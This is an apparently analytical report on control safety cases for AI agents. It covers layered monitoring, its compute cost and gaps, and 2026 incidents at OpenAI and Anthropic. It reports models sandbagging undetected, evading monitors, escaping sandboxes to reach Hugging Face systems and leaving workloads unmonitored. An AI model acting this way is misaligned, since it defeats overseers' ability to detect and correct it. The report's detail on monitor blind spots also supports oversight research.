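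Companies still have a reason to multiply the miss rates of separate layers, because rare failures are hard to measure directly. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one attack in ten million succeeds would take 30 million trials without a failure. Seven layers that each miss 10% of attacks would give the same figure if they failed independently, and a few hundred trials per layer could roughly estimate each miss rate. But almost all of the assurance would then come from assuming independence, which those trials do not test.

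The best reply is to test the layers together. A red-team test with every safeguard switched on measures how many attacks get through the whole system, including any that exploit a weakness the layers share. The company can also record which layers missed each attack. In 1,000 attacks, two independent layers with 10% miss rates would both miss about 10, while the layers with the shared weakness would both miss about 53. Joint testing cannot reveal a weakness that no attack in the test exploits, so this reply also depends on the red team's skill.

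The parts of an AI deployment can fail together for many reasons. The DeepMind reviewers compared AI systems with human employees and judged the AI systems more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. A thousand copies of a model have the same flaws, and a monitor from the same model family may share some of them. Human reviewers can also fail together if they work under the same time pressure or are tired by the same run of false alarms.

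If the agent helps write the tools that check its work, it could cause them to fail together. In the RobotCorp case, a tool therefore counts towards the required variety only if the agent played no part in making it. Reviewers also first read the code without the agent's explanation of the change, because a persuasive explanation could mislead all of them. The case still lists shared failures as an open doubt of high severity. It proposes measuring whether the tools miss the same defects, but there is no data yet.

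Monitors can also depend on the same source of information. If two monitors both look for signs of intent in the agent's chain of thought, an agent that leaves its intentions out could get past both.

### Astra's monitorability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks testers had given it.

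Astra's measured alignment improved over the same period. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. OpenAI also found it better at respecting security boundaries and doing only the work it had permission to do.

The two findings affect control and alignment arguments differently, as a simple division of the risk shows:

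risk = chance that the model attempts harm × chance that an attempt succeeds

An alignment argument depends on showing that the first factor is small. Astra's better conduct supports that argument, and the evasion results count less against it, because a model that evades monitors when instructed to may not do so unasked. A control argument sets the first factor to one and relies entirely on the second. Better conduct therefore cannot strengthen it, and adversarial tests reproduce the conditions under which the safeguards have to work.

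In the earlier example, if the catch rate fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of a success before the first catch would double from 0.5% to about 1%. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of Astra. The undetected underperformance also weakens the claim that a test has drawn out the model's full ability.

The objection also partly applies to alignment arguments, because the number of flags depends on the system that raises them. If that system relied on reasoning that Astra now leaves out, part of the apparent improvement could be due to misbehaviour going unnoticed. This is less likely if, as OpenAI reports, the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade.

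OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a control argument might still hold for harms that require long planning, because the agent would have to write down much of its plan, but it would be weaker for harms that take one short step, such as approving a bad code change. OpenAI describes alignment as its primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer, so it relies less on monitoring than a control safety case does.

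Outside researchers reacted strongly, though much of their reaction concerned Astra's design rather than these test results. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, explains that part of the model uses a "looped" design, in which data pass through the same block of the network several times without the model writing anything in between, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If a company gave up that saving to keep its model's reasoning readable, the extra computing would in effect be a control tax.

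Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if reports of the design were true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, worried that other developers might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

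Greenblatt was concerned about Astra itself. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes his remark that the model seems able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". If he is right, Astra may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down than OpenAI's phrase about tasks with little reasoning suggests.

In response to the early reports, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looped design to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and called strengthening it a core goal of OpenAI's research. OpenAI's overview does not identify the cause of the fall in monitorability, so it leaves open whether the looped design contributed.

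A company replacing Sol with Astra would need to repeat its red-team test whatever the cause, because the catch rate measured on Sol might overstate the rate for Astra. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests and added results for several older models to their safety documentation, so outsiders can follow the trend from one model to the next. But these results only measure how much a monitor can detect under OpenAI's test conditions, not the catch rate of another company's monitors or whether its staff would stop the agent in time.

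## Has any AI developer written such a safety case?

No developer appears to have published a complete control safety case. A complete one would name the outcome to prevent and the tolerated risk, report how well the safeguards held up against a red team, explain why those results should apply to the deployment, and give outsiders enough information to check the reasoning. OpenAI now requires safety cases for agents on its research systems but seems to keep them internal. Anthropic has published a long structured argument about the risks from its models, in which control plays a supporting role. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, but it relies on the model being unable to cause the harm.

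### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI already had a review process with some features of a safety case. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold that poses risks, and Safeguards Reports, which explain how the company designed its safeguards and checked that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy the model. The process roughly combines an inability argument with a control argument, but it guides decisions about deployment, and the incident that changed OpenAI's approach happened during a test.

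In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were taking internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, they got around the restrictions isolating them from the internet and exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure. They also set up unauthorised communication channels and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

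OpenAI's misalignment monitors were apparently not running on this workload. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August beyond high-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores). A cybersecurity evaluation does not obviously belong to either group. The expanded monitors did raise an alert when OpenAI later ran them on a replay of the recorded activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

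Without monitors, the catch rate on this workload would have been zero, regardless of the results of red-team tests on monitored workloads. OpenAI relied mainly on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and the sandbox failed.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring in steps. The August rules required it to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's inference involving tools. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment with tools.

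### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says this documentation would ideally be a full safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

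The Indian Express describes three technical parts of the guidelines, one of which covers alignment training. Developers would clean their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in the test environment, and track whether models can tell when they are being tested. They would also hide the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to conceal its intentions.

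For containment, developers would attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They would also attack every service the model could access during the run, such as a stored copy of web pages. For monitoring, they would run a live system designed to miss few misaligned actions. Its priority alerts would reach an on-call person and could pause the run automatically. Developers would keep transcripts of the agents' activity in uneditable storage so that investigators can trust the record.

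Containment and monitoring are control measures, and would matter even if alignment training failed. Hiding the chain of thought from graders is a training decision that protects a control measure. OpenAI's guidelines include it, which partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin only when the model is finished. But the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

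A training run is also harder to cover with a safety case than a deployment because the model keeps changing. Red-team results from one checkpoint are evidence about that checkpoint, but the model may be considerably more capable a week later. A case for the whole run would need either a margin for expected improvement, like the one-year margin in the example by Buhl and colleagues, or new tests at fixed points in the run.

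Under the guidelines, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

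These rules address the weakness Mylius identified in the 2025 scenario, where security staff could not overrule research managers under commercial pressure. A head of safety with a veto can stop a run before it starts, and the automatic pause does not depend on anyone's willingness to interrupt valuable work. However, the pause triggers when nobody responds to an alert, so someone can prevent it by acknowledging the alert and then dismissing it.

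The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would produce a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His outline of the document includes internal audits, an account of the remaining risk, and "pre-mortems", in which staff describe in advance how a run might go wrong. He worries about relying on lists of risks because they can omit the danger that matters.

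Mowshowitz also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at harm as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. This would help a control argument, because blocked attempts show how often the safeguards catch an agent in real use.

The September document gives instructions for writing a safety case, so it does not include test results for any particular run. The instructions call for adversarial tests of containment and stress tests of the model's alignment. Neither The Indian Express nor IT之家 mentions a numerical limit on risk or a method for extending test results to a complete run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

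### From proposal to operating rule

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI went further in October, with a plan to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically terminate any workload that falls short. The plan followed several incidents in which OpenAI's agents left workloads without effective monitoring.

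A monitoring safety case is narrower than a control safety case. It could show that monitors are running and catch most attacks without showing that staff would respond in time or that the sandbox would contain the AI. The relevance of the evidence also depends on how broadly OpenAI defines each category. If one category covered both routine data processing and hacking tests, evidence from the first would imply little about the second. Narrower categories would make the evidence more relevant but require more safety cases.

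OpenAI requires every research workload involving agents to be linked to an approved safety case. In November it introduced Control Room, a system that can enforce this rule. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that Control Room gives each research job an ID number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. If Control Room stops working, the software refuses all requests.

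OpenAI put Control Room's check in the software that runs its models because research code is decentralised and changes frequently. Control Room can therefore cut off a job even if the job's own code is faulty. But it checks whether a job has permission, so its effectiveness depends on how well that permission was reviewed. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not released independent test results for Control Room or figures on how often it has been used to stop jobs.

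*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of its whole process, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to each stage. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, rather than applying a numerical limit. The Safety Advisory Group may examine their decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

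OpenAI comes closest to a control argument at the research stage. It says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access. It restricts their privileges in sandboxes, separates them from the underlying computers with virtual machines, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries, or contact agents that OpenAI has isolated them from.

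OpenAI's use of its strongest models as the red team partly answers the objection that human testers may be less skilled than the agent. But a hostile model would have a reason to hide any weakness it found, and OpenAI's tests showed that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. The red team's failed attacks are therefore good evidence only if the company can show that the models really tried.

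IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that once OpenAI's staff start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to more of the internet, to the messaging service Slack, and to the company's code and infrastructure. At this stage OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level protections, together with real-time monitoring for data theft and attempts to bypass security limits. It therefore depends more on the model's good behaviour at a time when the model has access to more of what an attacker would want. The 2025 control sketch is set at this same stage.

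### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic committed in 2025 to writing a document that resembles a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's promise to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The document would identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

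Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* lists the routes to catastrophe the company considered. The model might insert backdoors into code, poison the training data of future models, copy its own weights outside the company or influence government decisions. It might also weaken safety research by doing slightly worse work across many tasks, which Anthropic calls "diffuse sandbagging".

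Anthropic found no sign that the model had consistent hidden goals. It based this on alignment audits, simulated tests and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. This is evidence for an alignment argument. Anthropic accepted that a model might still misbehave in rare circumstances and expected narrow, deliberately planted behaviours to be especially hard to find. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

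Anthropic's 186-page August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a more explicit argument. Its chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight claims. The first, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next three are mainly about alignment. Anthropic claims that known misalignment will cause little expected harm, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that hidden misalignment confined to certain situations will also cause little expected harm.

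The fifth and sixth claims concern control. The fifth is that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment and from misalignment confined to certain situations. Anthropic argues this separately for reversible threats, irreversible threats, diffuse sandbagging and use by outside customers. The sixth concerns a model with severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company, which is the case a control argument has to cover. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophe would be prevented in this case. It spends less than a page on this claim, compared with about twelve on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

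Some invented numbers show how much this division matters. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of unnoticed, pervasive misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would prevent catastrophe. If a misaligned model would certainly attempt one, the risk is:

0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.008, or 0.8%

A control argument replaces the 2% with 100%, which raises the result to 40%. The percentages are not Anthropic's, and the calculation ignores the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities. But if "somewhat likely" has roughly its ordinary meaning, the safeguards alone could not support a low risk rating, and most of the assurance has to come from alignment and inability.

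The report still contains much of the material for a control safety case. An appendix covers after-the-fact monitoring of Anthropic's internal use and evaluations of how well that monitoring works. It also covers measures that can stop an action, including security for the model weights, sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block requests. The chapter states its outcomes clearly by naming pathways to harm and assessing the risk of each. It also claims that the threat modelling is sufficient, which addresses the danger of an incomplete list.

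Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find than it expects. Either would weaken the alignment claims more than it would weaken a control argument. Anthropic also warns that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which would threaten both kinds of argument.

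SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In three incidents the company disclosed on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to operational security failures and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

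The August report also disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where contractors rated the models' answers, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there. A setting intended only for Anthropic's employees had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no monitoring system received the traffic.

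Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search all the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. The company read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. It conceded that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

These classifiers guard against misuse by people, so their absence doesn't directly affect the claims about misaligned models. But it matters for any control argument, because a company can test a safeguard thoroughly and still not notice that it is off somewhere else. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, which came out during the gap.

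The August report has had two reviews. For one, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge whether the report was honest. The model found the report mostly candid, but it criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Mythos 5 is one of the models the report assesses, so its praise could carry no weight in a control argument, but people can check its specific criticisms against the record.

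METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A review of this kind can find weak reasoning in the written argument but cannot establish that the monitors described in the appendix are running. A METR evaluator found a flaw in them in March through access to Anthropic's live systems.

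### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's closest equivalent to a control safety case is its scheming inability case. Its argument has been published and has received a critical outside review, unlike OpenAI's internal documents, but it would no longer hold once a model became capable enough to scheme.

Under DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve, according to the comparison on LessWrong. A control safety case would fit naturally into such a plan. No public example appears to exist, and the approval the framework describes is internal.

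### The outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Main relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Alignment, with one control claim |
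| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that monitors may have missed | Alignment and control |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Alignment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training runs | Alignment |

Apollo's assessment has the clearest structure. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims. Three concern alignment: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, and that models have not attempted it during internal use. The fourth is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. That claim would support a control argument, but only for attacks that require the model to reason in a form monitors can read.

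After its earlier stress test, METR may also assess OpenAI's monitors more broadly. That would provide the outside evidence that a control safety case most needs. But the two organisations have only a preliminary agreement and have not yet settled the scope. OpenAI acknowledges that the planned alignment assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

Transluce will see OpenAI's safety case documentation, though its task is to examine the alignment evaluations. It has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

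Many researchers objected that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

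Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 control sketch, made a similar criticism. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He wrote that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get employee-level access, instead of being hired for a specific job. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

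The publication rules give Apollo some protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

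Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Some such restrictions are reasonable, since access to model weights and security systems creates its own risks. But readers of the final reports will need to know what the assessors asked for and did not get.

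Time is another constraint. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The new assessments last longer, which should let people do more checking.

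Mowshowitz points out a more basic omission, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap for a control safety case, because an assessor could confirm that a monitor detects subversion in tests while nobody outside the company verifies that the monitor runs on every workload, or that staff stop an agent when the monitor raises an alert.

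### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act both concern how developers manage severe risks, but neither appears to require a safety case. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with both (OpenAI, 2026). It covers risk assessment and mitigation for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also covers model reporting, security, incident response and advice from outside experts.

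These subjects overlap with much of what a safety case contains. But a developer could address each of them with policies and test reports and still lack what Feakins and colleagues call the argument, which connects the evidence to a claim that a particular deployment is safe.

The rules may also have limited reach over agents that a company uses only internally. OpenAI applies the processes in its framework to covered models that it has deployed externally. It extends them to internal use "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight, which are the risks that a control safety case addresses. The framework's wording leaves open which internal deployments are included.

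OpenAI says the outside assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Such an assessment can supply evidence for a safety case, but a developer can undergo one without writing a safety case.

State governments have also gone to court. In September Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order halting development of ChatGPT until third parties approved its guardrails. Such an order would bring OpenAI closer to the position of a nuclear operator, which cannot start without outside approval. Mowshowitz reports that some commentators doubted the request on First Amendment grounds. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

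## How much computing does monitoring add?

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored. If an agent's work takes 100 hours of chip time, monitoring it takes about another 20. OpenAI describes this figure as a current estimate and cautions that the added computing varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads.

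### What the 20% covers

The estimate applies to the workloads covered by OpenAI's August monitoring rule: tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of Astra's inference with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the rule as covering all inference with Astra, but OpenAI's wording excludes conversations in which Astra has no tools.

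The 20% is measured against the computing used for monitored inference, not against everything OpenAI runs. Even on a cluster that ran only monitored inference and its monitors, monitoring would use a sixth of the total, because 100 hours of work would add 20 hours of monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* therefore overstates the share when it likens the figure to setting aside a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to police other models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* correctly explains that OpenAI is not devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to monitoring.

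The effect on OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of it is monitored, which the company did not disclose, according to The Next Web. Monitoring would add 2% to the total if monitored inference made up 10% of it, and 10% if monitored inference made up half.

Even within a monitored training run, the overhead applies only to inference, when the model attempts tasks, and not to the adjustment of its weights afterwards. If the attempts took 70% of the run's computing, a 20% overhead on them would add 14% to the whole run.

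The August estimate also predates OpenAI's current rules. By late October, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It was also monitoring most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. A separate version of the monitoring covered some outside customers' use of tools with models above the critical cybersecurity threshold. Wider coverage increases the total computing used for monitoring even if the overhead on each workload stays at 20%.

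Gaps in coverage make monitoring appear to need less computing than it does. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, Diario TI reports. The monitor did not check the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. If a monitor uses 20% as much computing as the traffic it reads but misses a tenth of the traffic it should read, it appears to add only 18%. A company whose safety case assumes full coverage would need the full 20%.

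### The four layers

OpenAI limits the compute that monitoring needs by using little on most activity and more only on suspicious cases. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe how the layers work.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as many concerning cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. Flagged activity goes to the reviewer, an AI model that checks the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

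If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check the purpose of an evaluation, and write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI has a security investigator for incidents that may need someone to step in, and an alignment investigator for behaviour that deserves further study. On sensitive workloads, a final layer compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

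OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. It is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and without the sample it would have no regular way to see what they miss. But finding no harmful acts in the sample is weak evidence that rare ones are absent. If 58 harmful acts got past the probes in a month, there would be a 5% chance that the sample included none of them (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05).

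OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer, without using the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of every turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work, which closes the gap that METR and Redwood Research found. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

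These exemptions make the August figure harder to interpret. The system OpenAI described in August ran activation classifiers on every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produced. The October design instead sends two major workloads to a stage that uses more computing. Neither news account of that design gives a new overhead figure.

When an attempt triggers a monitor during training, OpenAI keeps the attempt in the training data and leaves its score unchanged, mainly so that the model does not learn to hide misconduct. This also avoids wasting the computing used for the attempt.

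### Why the stages differ so much in cost

A probe adds little computation because it reuses the internal state that the agent's model has already computed. The simplest probe multiplies each number in that state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the state consists of 10,000 numbers and the model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, at roughly one multiplication per parameter, the probe's 10,000 multiplications are one ten-millionth of the model's. Even a separate probe on each of 100 layers would add only about 0.001%. More elaborate classifiers need more computation, and moving the internal data to wherever the probe runs adds overhead, but both could be many times larger than the simple probe's computation and still be small compared with the model's.

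Monitoring requires a second model to process the agent's text again. If that model is a tenth of the agent's size and reads each token once, it needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic the agent does. A model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time, so reading usually makes better use of the chips.

Monitoring needs much more computing if the reviewer keeps rereading the same text. Suppose an agent works for 20 turns of equal length and the reviewer reads the whole conversation after each one. It reads 1 turn, then 2, and so on up to 20, for a total of 210 turns, or 10.5 times the length of the conversation. A reviewer that would add 10% to the computing if it read everything once would now add 105%. The company can avoid most of this increase by storing the reviewer's earlier processing or by showing the reviewer only the latest turns, though showing only the latest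 turns makes it harder to notice an attack that the agent assembles over many turns.

Differences like these could explain much of the variation OpenAI reports. Monitoring would add a far smaller percentage of computing to a short evaluation with one review at the end than to a long coding session with frequent checks.

Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases in OpenAI's tests than monitors based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from a prompt it had optimised for Sol. Its account gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot compare the improvement with the cost of running each model.

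### A formula for the overhead

The cost of a staged monitor is the sum of what each stage uses, with every cost measured as a share of the inference it examines:

overhead = probe cost + (share reviewed × reviewer cost) + (share investigated × investigator cost)

The numbers in this example are invented. A probe adds 1% to the agent's computing and flags 10% of the agent's activity for a reviewer. The company also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the remaining 90%, or 4.5% of the total, so the reviewer reads 14.5% of all activity. The reviewer uses 10% as much computing as the agent used on the activity being reviewed. It passes 2% of its cases to an investigator, which uses as much computing as the agent did on the same activity.

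| Stage | Share of activity examined | Cost relative to that activity | Contribution to the overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 1% | 1.00% |
| Reviewer | 14.5% | 10% | 1.45% |
| Investigator | 0.29% | 100% | 0.29% |
| Total | | | 2.74% |

If the company dropped the probe and reviewed everything, the reviewer would add 10% to the computing used and the investigator 2%, for a total of 12%. That assumes the reviewer still passes on 2% of its cases to the investigator. It would probably pass on a smaller share of the activity that the probe would have let through, but the total could not fall below the reviewer's 10%.

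OpenAI's final layer adds another term of the same kind. If every investigated case also went through a cross-check that used as much computing as the investigation, the total would rise from about 2.7% to 3.0%. Running separate security and alignment investigators on every case would have the same effect. The late stages use a lot of computing per case but add very little to the total as long as few cases reach them.

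False alarms from the probe also add fairly little computing. If a more sensitive probe flagged 20% of activity instead of 10%, the overhead would rise to about 3.9%. At 50%, it would be 7.3%. The probe would stop saving computing only if it flagged more than about 91% of activity. A company can therefore tune its probes to miss few cases, as OpenAI does, provided that later stages remove the false alarms before they reach a person.

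Screening also makes it practical to use a better reviewer that needs more computing. Doubling the reviewer's computing from 10% to 20% would add 10 percentage points to the overhead if it read everything, but only about 1.5 points if it read 14.5%.

Exempting workloads from the first stage can add more computing than any of these changes. With the same invented numbers, traffic that skips the probe has an overhead of 12%. If half of all monitored inference skipped it, the average overhead would be about 7.4%, and if 80% did, it would be about 10.1%. Frontier training runs can be very large, so OpenAI's decision to send them directly to the reviewer may account for a substantial part of the computing it uses for monitoring.

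OpenAI's 20% figure could come from very different systems. A company that reviewed all activity would reach it if the reviewer used 18% and the investigator added 2%. A company that reviewed only 14.5% of activity would reach it if each review, with any investigation that followed, used about 1.3 times as much computing as the activity itself. OpenAI's August post does not divide the total among the stages, so another developer cannot tell from it whether better probes or a more efficient reviewer would save more computing.

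### What the random sample buys

The savings from screening depend on the probe recognising the attack. In the invented example, an attack that never triggers the probe can reach the reviewer only through the random sample. If the reviewer recognises 80% of such attacks when it reads them, a 5% sample catches only 4% of them.

The formula from the safety case, s/(s + c), then gives the chance that an attack succeeds before the company catches one. The next table keeps the earlier assumption that 0.1% of attempts succeed and that the first catch ends the deployment:

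| Share of unflagged activity reviewed | Monitoring overhead | Catch rate for an attack the probe cannot see | Chance of a success before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 0% | Almost certain eventually |
| 5% | 2.7% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 40% | 0.25% |
| 100% (no probe needed) | 12% | 80% | 0.12% |

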